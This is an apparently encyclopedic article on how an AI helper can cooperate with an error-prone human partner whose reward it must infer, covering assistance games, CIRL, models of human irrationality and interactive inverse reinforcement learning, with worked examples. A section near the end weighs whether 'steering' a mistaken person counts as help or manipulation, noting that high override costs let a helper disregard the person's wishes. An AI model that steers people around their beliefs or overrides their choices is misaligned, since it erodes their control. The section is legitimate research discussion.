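# Cooperating with a suboptimal partner when the joint reward is unknown

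## Two agents, one reward, and only one of them knows it

Cooperation with a suboptimal partner under an unknown joint reward is a problem in sequential decision theory, on the border between game theory and machine learning. Two agents act in the same environment and share one goal. The partner, usually a person, knows the goal but makes mistakes in pursuing it. The helper, usually a machine, doesn't know the goal and never observes the reward, but must act so that the pair does well. The problem matters for the design of assistants because people can seldom write down exactly what they want or act on it flawlessly.

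A small example illustrates most of what follows. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) put a cart on a 7×7 grid with locked doors between adjacent cells. At each step, the helper unlocks two of the four doors around the cart for that step only, and the partner pushes the cart north, east, south or west. If the door in that direction is locked, the cart stays where it is. Three places on the grid are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and each gives its points only once. Only the partner knows where they are.

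### The cart as a decision process

The *state* holds whatever bears on what happens next: here the cart's cell and which of the three payouts remain, which makes 49 × 8 = 392 states. The helper has six *actions* (the ways to pick two doors out of four) and the partner has four. A *transition function* P gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the two actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The *joint reward* r attaches a number to each state, and it is joint because the same number counts for both agents. If the next state depends only on the present state and actions, whatever route led there, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP). For two agents with a common reward, Kleine Büning and colleagues write it as

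(S, A₁, A₂, P, r, γ)

where S is the set of states, A₁ and A₂ are the actions of helper and partner, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Both agents know P. Only the partner knows r.

Discounting makes early points worth more than late ones: a reward that arrives after t steps counts γᵗ times its face value. (The arithmetic is the same as for an episode that has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step.) The *value* of a pair of policies, π₁ for the helper and π₂ for the partner, is the discounted reward they can expect from a starting state s₀:

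V(π₁, π₂) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ]

Suppose γ is 0.9, the cart starts in the centre, and the three places each lie two moves away, with 3 points to the east, 2 to the north and 1 to the west. Whatever order the cart visits them in, it reaches them after 2, 6 and 10 moves. The best order goes from the largest reward to the smallest and has a value of 0.81 × 3 + 0.53 × 2 + 0.35 × 1, or about 3.84. If the helper mistook the western place for the best one and unlocked doors only along the reverse tour, even a perfect partner could get at most about 2.92.

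The difference, 0.92, is the helper's *regret* for that episode: the reward lost compared with a stated best alternative. The choice of alternative matters. In the model of Kleine Büning and colleagues the helper commits to a policy at the start of each episode, the partner sees it and replies with a policy π₂(π₁), and the benchmark is the best the helper could have got from this partner:

V* = max over π₁ of V(π₁, π₂(π₁))

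regret of π₁ = V* − V(π₁, π₂(π₁))

A clumsy partner lowers V* itself, so a helper can have no regret even when the cart collects very little. Low regret is therefore evidence about the helper's choices, not about how well the pair did.

### Three difficulties in one maze

Three separate things can go wrong between the helper and the partner, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

If the partner never errs and hears the helper's policy before moving, the helper lacks only information about the reward. If it knew the reward, it could compute the best joint policy and play its own half; Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that a partner who replies optimally then achieves the full joint optimum. An older experiment, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), gives a rough idea of how much the missing information matters. Twelve graduate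 students fetched wood, food or gold across a grid of 49 cells while an assistant that did not know the errand tried to open the right door ahead of them. Two versions of the assistant cut the students' actions by 55 and 51 per cent. Opening doors at random would have cut them by 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the errand by 78 per cent. Even that assistant could not eliminate every action, because the student always opened the first door. Not knowing the errand therefore reduced the savings by 23 to 27 percentage points, although the students were not flawless partners. Some kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, and the savings stayed near half even on poor routes.

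In another version of the maze, the helper knows exactly where the points are, but the partner is wrong about how the maze works. A single place worth 3 points lies two moves away by a short route and six by a long one, and the partner wrongly believes that a door on the short route nearly always jams. If the helper makes both routes available, the partner takes the long one, for a value of about 1.59. If the helper keeps the long route shut, the partner takes the short one, for 2.43. The helper has nothing to learn about the reward, but it has to plan around the partner's error. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies the general case, in which two agents have the same reward function but disagree about the transition probabilities. Its motivating example is a driver who overweights rare events and overrides a self-driving car when it would have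 done better alone. The paper shows that a helper that knows the partner's mistaken model does at least as well as one that assumes the partner sees the world correctly, but that the joint optimum may be out of reach for both. In the maze, a partner more afraid of the jam might give up on the 3 points once the long route closed and settle for something worse nearby. The helper should then leave the long route open and accept the delay.

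In the last version, both agents know the reward and plan perfectly, but neither hears the other's plan, so they have no way to coordinate their choices. A place worth 3 points lies in each of the four directions. Every pair of doors is an equally good choice, and so is every push, but the helper wastes the step if it unlocks the north and east doors while the partner pushes south. If both choose at random, a mismatch like this happens on the first move half the time.

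Driving is the standard example, since it is safe for everyone to keep left or for everyone to keep right, but not for some to do each. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Hammond and colleagues also point out that if the agents can communicate, one can simply announce what it will do and the other can follow, since neither has any reason to lie or deviate. Commitment serves the same purpose in the model of Kleine Büning and colleagues, and assuming it removes much of the third difficulty from their version of the problem.

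Sharing a goal does not guarantee good cooperation when the partner who knows the reward does not announce it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the two purposes that the partner's actions serve. They earn reward, and they are also the helper's only signal of what the partner wants, but the two agents start without a shared way to interpret these signals.

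In practice, these difficulties occur together and are hard to tell apart. A partner may push west because something valuable is there, because it slipped, or because it guessed that the western door would be the open one. The helper sees the same push in each case.

### Team play, bargaining and imitation

The most closely related problem is ordinary team play, in which all the players know the reward. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) describes multiagent MDPs as cooperative games in which all agents share one utility function, and looks for coordination through imposed conventions or learning. In *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Boutilier adds the state of the coordination mechanism to the decision problem, because an agent cannot tell what a situation is worth until it knows whether the team will coordinate there.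 When one player does not know the reward, the others' moves still contribute to the team's outcome, but they also give that player evidence about what the reward is.

In bargaining, each party knows well enough what it wants, but the parties want different things. If the helper in the maze earned points only from the western place and the partner only from the eastern one, the helper could hold the eastern doors shut until it got its way, and the partner might benefit from hiding where it was heading. A common reward removes both motives. Hammond and colleagues say agents have a common interest only if their preferences over outcomes are identical. Two teammates who win or lose a prize together meet this condition, but two agents who each want the same prize for themselves do not.

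Imitation can work when the learner has the same task as the expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward. The helper in the maze has a different task from its partner. It cannot push the cart, and the partner never unlocks a door, so even a perfect record of the partner's pushes contains no example of what the helper should do. Fern and colleagues compare the assistant to a secretary, whom we expect to learn our habits but not to replace us.

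### Why this counts as an alignment problem

The helper and its partner have the same interests by definition, but the helper can still be misaligned if it has false beliefs about what those interests are. A helper that is wrongly certain that the western place holds the 3 points will open the same doors as one that prefers the west, and the partner loses 0.92 points either way. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) contrast AI alignment with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to find incentives for an employee who has his own desires, whereas an artificial agent need not have any. On their account, misalignment in AI comes entirely from the gap in information, because designers could program in the correct reward function if they could state it.

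"Entirely" is too strong for systems whose objectives emerge from training, because a developer may know what the objective should be and still fail to instil it. The formal problem starts after that step has succeeded. The helper already aims at the partner's reward, and the question is how it can do well when it has to learn what that reward is from someone who makes mistakes.

### Inferring a reward and playing for it

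The basic tool for finding out the reward is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which reverses reinforcement learning by starting from behaviour and looking for the reward behind it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and characterises the set of all reward functions that would make it so. That set always contains more than one function. If the partner can take the north or east door and goes east, the east might hold 3 points, or it might hold 1 point and the north nothing. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits, because every move is then equally good.

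Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two problems with running IRL on a person and giving the resulting reward to a robot. First, the robot would adopt the person's desires as its own. A robot that has watched someone in the morning should conclude that the person wants coffee, not want coffee itself. Having the robot maximize the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, solves this problem. Second, the plan assumes that the person performs the task efficiently while the robot watches, which leaves no room for the person to explain or for the robot to ask questions.

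Their alternative is the *assistance game*, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It adds to the two-agent MDP a parameter θ that fixes the reward. At the start, θ is drawn from a distribution that both agents know, but only the partner sees its value. Both agents then act at each step and receive the same reward R(s, a₁, a₂; θ). In the maze, θ is the placement of the three prizes. With the centre cell excluded, there are 48 × 47 × 46 = 103,776 placements. The helper starts with a probability for each and revises these probabilities as it watches the partner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the helper needs to remember only these probabilities and the current state to play its part in an optimal pair of policies. They also show that a single planner could find such a pair by solving a problem with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where Θ is the set of possible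 θ. For the cart, that is about 41 million states. This problem is much smaller than the general case of two agents with private histories, but it is still a heavy computation for a toy example.

### From hidden goals to an erring partner

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit the assistance game to the CIRL paper and earlier work by Fern's group. The group's first version, a 2007 conference paper by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, already treated the user's goal as the hidden part of the state. Fern and Tadepalli named the model the *hidden-goal MDP* in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), and the 2014 journal article combined the theory with the experiments on people.

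A hidden-goal MDP has a finite list of possible goals and a user who picks one, and the user and assistant take turns. The user's policy "need not be optimal in any sense", so the model allowed for a suboptimal partner from the beginning. With users this general, finding the best assistance is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a certain outcome, and nobody knows an efficient general method for PSPACE-complete problems. The proof relies on a user whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues therefore studied an easier case, in which the user is competent alone, accepts useful help and loses nothing by ignoring help that isn't useful. In that case, a simple assistant that looks only one step ahead can limit its regret, measured against an assistant that knows the goal, to an amount that grows logarithmically with the number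 of goals.

This model treats the user as part of the environment. The assistant predicts what the user will do, but the user doesn't consider what the assistant is learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled the person as a second player, who may give up a little reward now to show the robot what the reward is. But their optimal pair of policies is the best the two could do if they agreed on everything beforehand, and they left open how two independent agents would arrive at it. The 2017 work on mistaken world models then accounted for the partner's errors, but only for a helper that knew the reward.

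Kleine Büning and colleagues addressed the two gaps together in 2022. Their helper neither knows nor observes the joint reward, both agents act at the same time, and the partner may respond suboptimally to the helper's policy. Their central idea is that the helper's policy shapes the environment in which it observes the partner. In a maze, for example, the helper can change the partner's routes by choosing which doors open. They show that with enough influence over the transitions, the helper can learn the reward efficiently. The setting still favours the helper, because it knows exactly how actions affect transitions and the partner learns its whole policy before moving. They propose, as a natural next step, studying a partner who sees only the helper's actions.

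## What it means for a partner to be suboptimal

Suppose the helper knows the joint reward, so the only remaining problem is the partner's errors. A partner is *suboptimal* if its policy is not the best reply to the helper's policy under that reward. This covers both a person who knows the right move but sometimes fumbles it and a person who confidently makes the same wrong move every time. A helper that works well with one may work badly with the other.

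A two-room example shows how the partner's errors change the helper's choice. The helper opens room A or room B, and the partner then makes one of two moves inside. In room A, one move is worth 1 and the other 0, while in room B both are worth 0.8. The best joint plan is to open room A and make the move worth 1, but the helper can't control which move the partner makes.

### Slips

An *ε-greedy* partner plays a best reply with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. With two actions to choose from, it picks the better one with probability 1 − ε/2, because a random pick is right half the time. Room A is then worth 1 − ε/2 on average, and the helper should open it as long as ε is below 0.4. The model is simple, but it ignores how bad each mistake is, so an ε-greedy driver is as likely to turn into a wall as into a slightly slower street.

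A *Boltzmann-rational* partner makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If the helper has committed to π₁, the partner picks action b in state s with probability

π₂(b | s, π₁) = exp(β Q(s, b)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b′))

where the sum runs over all the partner's actions b′. Q(s, b) is the value of taking action b now and replying perfectly from then on. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the partner picks the better action: at 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play.

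At β = 1, the partner makes the better move in room A with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Room A is therefore worth about 0.73 and room B 0.8, so the helper should open B even though the best joint plan uses A. The two rooms are equally good when e^β/(e^β + 1) = 0.8, which gives β = ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is higher than this, the partner is reliable enough that the helper should open A.

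So the helper needs to know β as well as the reward. The same is true in game theory, where a noisy reply of this kind goes by the name of quantal response. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), the leader works out its best strategy from the follower's cost function together with its rationality coefficient. The number also means little without the units of the reward. If every payoff in the two rooms were ten times larger, a partner with β = 1 would almost never miss the better move. (A helper that doesn't know the reward has to infer β along with it.)

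Noise in the environment is separate from a partner's suboptimality. In the maze experiments of Kleine Büning and colleagues, an attempted push succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the cart rolls to a random neighbouring cell. This would happen to an optimal partner too, and both agents can plan for it.

### Mistakes that repeat

Under both models, once the helper knows ε or β, seeing the partner slip today does not help it predict what the partner will do tomorrow. Real people behave more consistently than these models imply. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is better. A Boltzmann model with a known reward still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that a person settles on a whole policy, with better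 policies more likely, so each observed move is evidence about later ones. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup, their model predicted real players far more accurately than the Boltzmann model did.

The difference matters to the helper even when the average error rate is the same. Suppose 73 per cent of partners always make the better move in room A and the other 27 per cent always make the worse one. Room B earns 8 points over ten rounds. A helper that tries room A once, then stays if the partner makes the better move and switches to B if not, earns 10 points with the first kind of partner and 7.2 with the second, or about 9.2 on average. With a Boltzmann partner at β = 1, the trial would be wasted, because one good move in room A doesn't make the next one more likely.

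Where might consistent mistakes come from? Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the Bellman update, the calculation that a perfect planner repeats to find the value of each state:

V(s) = max over b of Σ P(s′ | s, b) [ r(s, b, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

For each action, the planner averages the reward plus the discounted future value over the possible next states, then takes the action with the highest average. Chan and colleagues model errors by changing one part of this calculation at a time. Softening the maximum gives Boltzmann choice. Changing the transition probabilities P gives a partner with false beliefs about how the world works. One version, the illusion of control, raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2, a push with two possible outcomes that works 80 per cent of the time appears to work 94 per cent of the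 time. Changing the reward r can give a partner who weighs losses more heavily than gains, and lowering the discount factor γ gives a short-sighted one.

A partner with false beliefs may plan perfectly from a wrong model of its environment. If it mixes up the two moves in room A, it will earn nothing there, and a higher β only makes it choose the wrong move more reliably. Evidence could in principle correct its beliefs. A short-sighted partner may have no false beliefs, but it gives less weight to later rewards. Offered 0.5 points now or 1 point in three steps, a planner with γ = 0.9 waits because it values the later point at 0.73, while one with γ = 0.7 values it at 0.34 and takes the half point.

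*Hyperbolic discounting* is a kind of short-sightedness that can make people change their minds as they approach a reward. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. Suppose k = 1 and a person is walking towards a doughnut worth 0.5, with a meal worth 1 three steps beyond it. Three steps before the doughnut, the meal looks better (0.14 against 0.13). One step before it, the doughnut looks better (0.25 against 0.20). An observer who sees only the behaviour might be unable to tell this person from someone who prefers doughnuts, but a helper that knows the reward can treat the switch as an error.

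### The best policy to commit to

If the partner always responds optimally, the helper only needs to commit to its half of the best joint policy, because the partner's response will do at least as well as the other half. Kleine Büning and colleagues note that the helper can find this policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

With a Boltzmann partner at β = 1, the same policy opens room A and loses 0.07 points compared with opening room B. The helper only has to compare two numbers here, but in longer tasks there may be no single best commitment. Kleine Büning and colleagues call a commitment *dominating* if it does at least as well as every other one from every starting state. They prove that a dominating commitment may not exist when the partner chooses actions in proportion to any strictly increasing function of their value, which includes Boltzmann choice.

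Their counterexample is a junction where the partner can turn left into a room with a prize or right into a corridor. In the corridor, only the helper's action matters, and it opens either a room with a smaller prize or an empty room. Suppose the prizes are worth 2 and 1, β = 1, and there is no discounting. If the helper commits to opening the room with the smaller prize, the partner compares 2 with 1, turns left with probability 0.73 and earns 1.73 on average. If the helper commits to the empty room, the partner compares 2 with 0, turns left with probability 0.88 and earns 1.76. The helper should therefore commit to the empty room when the partner starts at the junction, because this makes the wrong turn less attractive, but should open the room with the prize when the partner starts in the corridor.

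This breaks *dynamic programming*, the standard way to solve an MDP. Dynamic programming finds the best actions in the last states first, then treats those states' values as fixed as it works backwards to earlier ones. This works in an ordinary MDP because the best plan from a state onwards doesn't depend on how the agent got there, but at the junction it does. Working backwards, the helper would choose the smaller prize in the corridor, since 1 is more than 0, and would never consider the promise that earns 1.76.

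The promise also has to be credible, because the benefit disappears if the partner expects the helper to relent. The partner still turns right 12 per cent of the time, and the helper must then open the empty room even though it would do better to relent.

An ε-greedy partner causes a different problem because it plans as if it will never make a mistake. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the partner has two moves to choose from at each step, so it picks the wrong one 10% of the time. It first chooses between a near room worth 1 and a far room. In the far room, the helper can either offer a gamble, in which the right move earns 2 and the wrong one loses 17, or make both moves worth nothing. Once the partner is there, the gamble is the better choice, since it is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 17 = 0.1 on average. But a partner that expects to earn 2 will usually go to the far room, so the pair averages 0.19 from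 the start. If the helper makes the far room worthless, the partner will usually go to the near room, and the pair averages 0.90.

Kleine Büning and colleagues offer approximate algorithms that do work backwards, but with two value functions. One, V̂, stands for what the partner expects and assumes it will make no mistakes later. The other, V, is the helper's estimate of what the pair will actually earn. In each state, the algorithm for Boltzmann partners

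1. uses V̂ to predict how likely the partner is to take each action, for every action the helper might take;
2. picks the helper's action with the highest V given those probabilities;
3. updates V with the average result, and V̂ with the result of the partner's best action.

It repeats this until V settles. The ε-greedy version differs mainly in how it predicts the partner's action.

These algorithms act as if a dominating commitment existed. They handle the two rooms correctly, since V already accounts for the slip in room A. At the junction, the Boltzmann version opens the smaller prize and loses only 0.03 points. The ε-greedy version chooses the gamble in the far room and loses 0.71 of a possible 0.90, so the approximation can be poor in a case designed to make it fail.

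The simulation results were more favorable. Kleine Büning and colleagues compared the algorithms with a helper that played its half of the best joint policy, both in the maze and in random MDPs with 200 states. The Boltzmann version got more reward throughout, with the largest advantage when β was low and almost none at β = 20. The ε-greedy version also did better whenever the partner made errors. Allowing for errors evidently works better than ignoring them in these environments, but the comparison doesn't measure how far the algorithms fall short of the best commitment.

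### A partner who can take over

In the helper-AI problem of Dimitrakakis and colleagues, the partner carries out its plans without error but bases them on a false model of the world, while the helper has the correct one. In their experiments, the partner can also override any of the helper's actions. Doing so incurs an intervention cost c(s), which represents the effort of stepping in and is subtracted from the joint reward.

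In an example with invented numbers, a driver overestimates the risk of an accident by a factor of 25 and loses 100 points for an accident.

| Lane | Points before accidents | True accident risk | True value | Value to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.3% | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Middle | 8 | 0.1% | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Slow | 6 | 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Let the intervention cost be 1. If the helper heads for the fast lane, the driver takes over and moves to the slow lane, and the pair earns 6 − 1 = 5. If the helper takes the middle lane, the driver would prefer the slow lane but expects to gain only half a point by switching, which is less than the intervention cost. The driver therefore doesn't take over, and the pair earns 7.9. A driver alone would have earned 6. So if the helper has the correct model but assumes the driver shares it, it heads for the fast lane and does worse than no helper.

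The helper can do slightly better by randomising if the driver must decide whether to take over before seeing which lane is chosen. If the helper commits to the fast lane one time in six and the middle lane otherwise, the driver values this mixture at 5, the same as taking over, while its true value is 8.2. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) gives a small game with the same pattern, in which committing to an even mixture raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3.5. The best mixture leaves the follower indifferent, and a leader restricted to deterministic policies gains nothing.

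The algorithm of Dimitrakakis and colleagues searches for such mixtures by working backwards from the last step. In each state, it considers the partner's possible actions one at a time. For each action, it solves a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) to find the mixture of helper actions that gives the highest reward under the true model, among those for which the partner, using its own model, likes that action at least as much as any other. It keeps the best of these mixtures and moves back one step. Like the later algorithms, this one is approximate, because the helper's future commitments affect what the partner does now. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient general method.

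They tested it in two simulations of 100 steps each. In one, a driver overestimated the risk of accidents on a motorway by a factor of up to 50. In the other, a person gathered food and maintained a shelter on a 5×5 grid, and overestimated how often moves go wrong, especially diagonal ones. In both, a helper that knew the partner's false model earned considerably more reward than one that assumed the partner was right about the world, and also more than the partner earned alone. When the penalty for intervening was small, the helper that ignored the error did worse than the partner alone, as in the three-lane example. Larger penalties brought the results closer to the joint optimum, because the partner interfered less. Randomised policies did only slightly better than deterministic ones.

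The theory is less helpful for judging how much is at stake. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that ignoring the partner's error reduces the total reward by at most 2γD/(1 − γ)² compared with the joint optimum, where D is the largest total difference between the two models' probabilities for the next state. The simulations use a γ of 0.95, which makes the limit 760D. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 20 under any policy, so the limit is informative only when D is below about 0.026, which means the partner is very nearly right.

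### Learning what the partner gets wrong

A real helper would seldom know the partner's false model in advance, but it may not need to know it exactly. In experiments reported in *Multi-view Sequential Games*, Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (2017) found that a helper could be useful even with inaccurate beliefs about the human's model. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) had the helper infer both the false model and the override cost from the partner's behaviour.

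They also changed the order of play. The helper no longer reveals a whole policy. It proposes one action at a time, and the person either lets it happen or overrides it. In the three lanes, this removes the benefit of randomising, since the driver would take over whenever the fast lane came up. Çelikok and colleagues assume that the person expects the helper to agree with them from the next step onwards. Such a person overrides an action a exactly when

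V(s) − Q(s, a) > c

where V and Q are the values the person believes in and c is the cost of overriding. Each decision is therefore evidence. An override shows that the proposed action looked worse than the person's favourite by more than c, and an acceptance shows that it didn't. The helper starts with a set of candidate models and costs and discards those that don't fit.

Çelikok and colleagues tried this on the food-and-shelter task with a mistaken person, who believed that diagonal moves always fail and other moves fail 55 per cent of the time, when the true rate was 10 per cent for both. The helper identified the person's model within about ten steps and then earned more reward than the person alone or a helper that ignored the person's beliefs. When the researchers swapped the models, so that the person was right and the helper wrong, the helper learned from the overrides to act much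 as the person would have.

Their other experiment used hyperbolic discounting. A person wants to eat at a vegan restaurant, but the shortest way there passes a doughnut shop, and they give in when they get close. A detour that avoids the shop is two steps longer. When the penalty for overriding the helper was 0.2 or less, the person always took over, and the helper couldn't keep them from the doughnuts. At 0.4 or more, the helper could drive straight past the shop. Between those values, the helper first tried the direct route, and after an override it switched to the detour, which the person accepted.

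These results are encouraging, but the case was favourable because the people were simulated and followed the override rule that the helper used to interpret them. A person who overrides out of habit, or because they have stopped watching the road, would give the helper misleading evidence.

### Is steering help or manipulation?

Dimitrakakis and colleagues call it *steering* when the helper chooses its policy to change what a mistaken partner does. There is a good case that this is simply help. The driver in the middle lane ends up with 7.9 points instead of 6, by a standard the driver shares. The helper announces what it will do, and the driver can still take over. The helper also has no neutral alternative, because it has to choose some lane, and acting as if the driver had no false beliefs leaves the pair with 5 points. According to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight*, an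 account of work by a group that studies steering, making one agent more accurate can worsen the joint result unless that agent allows for the other's imperfections.

The objection to steering is that it works around the false belief without correcting it. The helper chooses the middle lane because it has calculated how much the driver will tolerate. The same account from Saarland describes a more direct kind of steering, in which the AI makes some actions take more effort or changes how much influence the person's actions seem to have. In machine learning terms, it classes this as a form of adversarial attack on the human. And if the helper's model of the world is wrong, the same algorithm will lead a well-informed partner into worse choices.

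Çelikok and colleagues try to protect the person by never letting the helper prohibit an option, and they reject earlier remedies for inconsistent preferences that removed choices. Their rule would presumably forbid the helper in the maze to keep a long route shut so that a nervous partner takes the short one. But the freedom to refuse is worth little when the override cost is high. In the doughnut experiment, a high enough override cost lets the helper ignore the person's wishes altogether. Even a low override cost can let losses add up. A person who expects the helper to agree with them from the next step onwards will accept any action that seems to lose them less than the override cost, c. With c = 0.05, they could lose almost 5 points by their own estimate over 100 such steps without overriding the helper once.

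Correcting the false belief avoids much of this. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), a robot chose actions that taught simulated people how it really moves. Their beliefs became accurate much faster than when the robot didn't try to teach, and in all but one setting the robot stopped teaching once those beliefs were accurate enough. But teaching can take too long. Çelikok and colleagues describe a helper and a person who together operate a rover that looks for good rocks. The rover's sensor is reliable, but the person thinks it is poor. The helper can repeat measurements until the person is convinced, but that may take longer than driving to every rock.

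Teaching also doesn't help someone who knows all the facts and still can't wait. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) models an AI that can change how a person discounts the future or what they find rewarding, and assumes that the effects are temporary. Changing what someone finds rewarding is harder to defend than steering them, because steering counted as help when judged by the person's own reward, which this intervention changes. The detour around the doughnut shop is easier to defend than either, because the person had asked in advance to be driven to the vegan restaurant and would have regretted the doughnut.

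## Learning the reward by changing what the partner faces

In the three-lane example, the helper could plan around the driver's false beliefs because it knew the reward. A helper that doesn't know the reward can learn about it from how the partner responds to its commitment. If the helper in the maze opens only doors that lead west, the partner goes west wherever the prizes are, and the helper learns almost nothing. If it leaves routes open to both east and west, the partner's choice is evidence of which side is worth more.

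Kleine Büning and colleagues built their interactive version of IRL on this idea. In ordinary IRL, the observer watches an expert in one fixed environment and can learn only from what the expert does there.

### The problem the partner has to solve

The two agents play a series of episodes with the same unknown reward. As before, the helper commits to a policy π₁ at the start of each episode and the partner replies with π₂. When the episode ends, the helper observes either all of π₂ or only the *trajectory*, the list of states and actions that occurred.

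Observing the partner's whole policy is a strong assumption. In the maze, it means the helper learns what the partner would do in all 392 states, including those the cart never reached. Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be reasonable if episodes are long enough or if the helper repeats a commitment several times. In their experiments with trajectories, each episode had a one in ten chance of ending at each step, so the helper saw about ten steps per episode.

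Once the helper has committed, the partner can treat the helper's behaviour as part of the environment. The partner's transition probabilities are an average over the helper's actions a:

P_π₁(s′ | s, b) = Σ π₁(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

If the helper always opens the north and east doors of a cell, a push north works there and a push south doesn't. If it opens north and east half the time and south and west the other half, every push works half the time. The partner therefore faces an ordinary single-agent MDP. Only the transitions change between episodes, while the states, actions, discount factor and reward stay the same.

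### What a reply rules out

Suppose the partner replies optimally and the helper sees the whole reply. A reward function is *feasible* if the reply would be optimal under it. To find the feasible rewards, treat r as a list with one number per state. Let P₂ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the partner follows its reply, and P_b the matrix when it takes action b in every state, with the helper's commitment the same in both. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so V = r + γP₂V, which rearranges to

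V = (I − γP₂)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The reply is optimal exactly when the partner can't gain in any state by taking some other action b once and then going back to its reply. The reward for the present state is the same either way, so only the next state matters, and the condition is P₂V ≥ P_bV in every state. Substituting for V gives

(P₂ − P_b)(I − γP₂)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action b

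The inverse matrix equals I + γP₂ + γ²P₂² + …, which counts the discounted future visits to each state. Multiplying it by r gives each state's value. The factor P₂ − P_b compares where the partner's chosen action leads with where action b would have led. Ng and Russell introduced the condition in the original work on IRL, and Kleine Büning and colleagues adapted it by letting both matrices depend on the helper's commitment.

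Each inequality is linear in r, so it eliminates every reward on one side of a flat boundary. The cart has 392 states, and the partner had three other pushes available in each, so one full reply gives 392 × 3 = 1,176 inequalities. After several episodes, a reward is feasible only if it satisfies the inequalities from all of them. Repeating a commitment usually produces the same reply and the same inequalities, but a new commitment changes the matrices and can eliminate rewards that satisfied all the earlier inequalities.

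### Why the scale and the zero point stay unknown

No experiment can rule out a *positive affine transformation* of the reward r, which multiplies r by a positive number λ and adds a constant c in every state. Each policy's value V then becomes λV + c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, for instance, an extra point in every state adds 10 to the value of every policy. The order of the policies doesn't change, so rewards of 3, 1 and 0 are indistinguishable from 7, 3 and 1 (λ = 2, c = 1). If λ were 0, the reward would be constant and would fit any behaviour.

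Rewards that differ only by a positive affine change lead to the same best joint policy, so the helper can ignore the difference between them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this *representational* unidentifiability and compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars. *Experimental* unidentifiability is more serious because the two rewards fit the partner's behaviour in the environments tried so far but would lead to different behaviour in another one. For example, a partner who always walks to place x may care only about x, or may also like place y, though a little less. A maze in which x is far away and y is near can show which is true.

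### Measuring with a lottery

Suppose three places are worth 3, 1 and 0 points. If the helper only offers the partner choices between two places, it can learn their order but not how far apart their values are. A partner with rewards of 3, 2.9 and 0 would make the same choices, even though it would lose only 0.1 points, rather than 2, by ending up in the second-best place instead of the best.

The helper can learn the spacing between the rewards by offering the partner a gamble. One push leads to the middle place for certain, and the other leads to the best place with probability p and otherwise to the worst. A helper with enough control over the maze can create this gamble by randomising which route it opens. The gamble is worth 3p and the certain option is worth 1, so the partner is indifferent when p is 1/3.

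The helper can find this point by repeatedly halving the range. At p = 1/2 the partner gambles, at 1/4 it takes the middle place, at 3/8 it gambles and at 5/16 it takes the middle place. After these four replies, the helper knows the switch comes between 0.31 and 0.38. If the worst place is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the middle place must be worth the value of p at the switch. For the partner with rewards of 3, 2.9 and 0, the switch would come at 0.97.

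The helper can also learn the relative value of two prizes by varying delay instead of chance. Suppose the episode ends at the first prize, empty cells are worth nothing and γ is 0.9. The partner will then walk ten extra steps to reach 3 points instead of 1, but not eleven. If the helper can lengthen one of the routes, it can find this switching point and infer that the smaller prize is worth between 31 and 35 per cent of the larger one.

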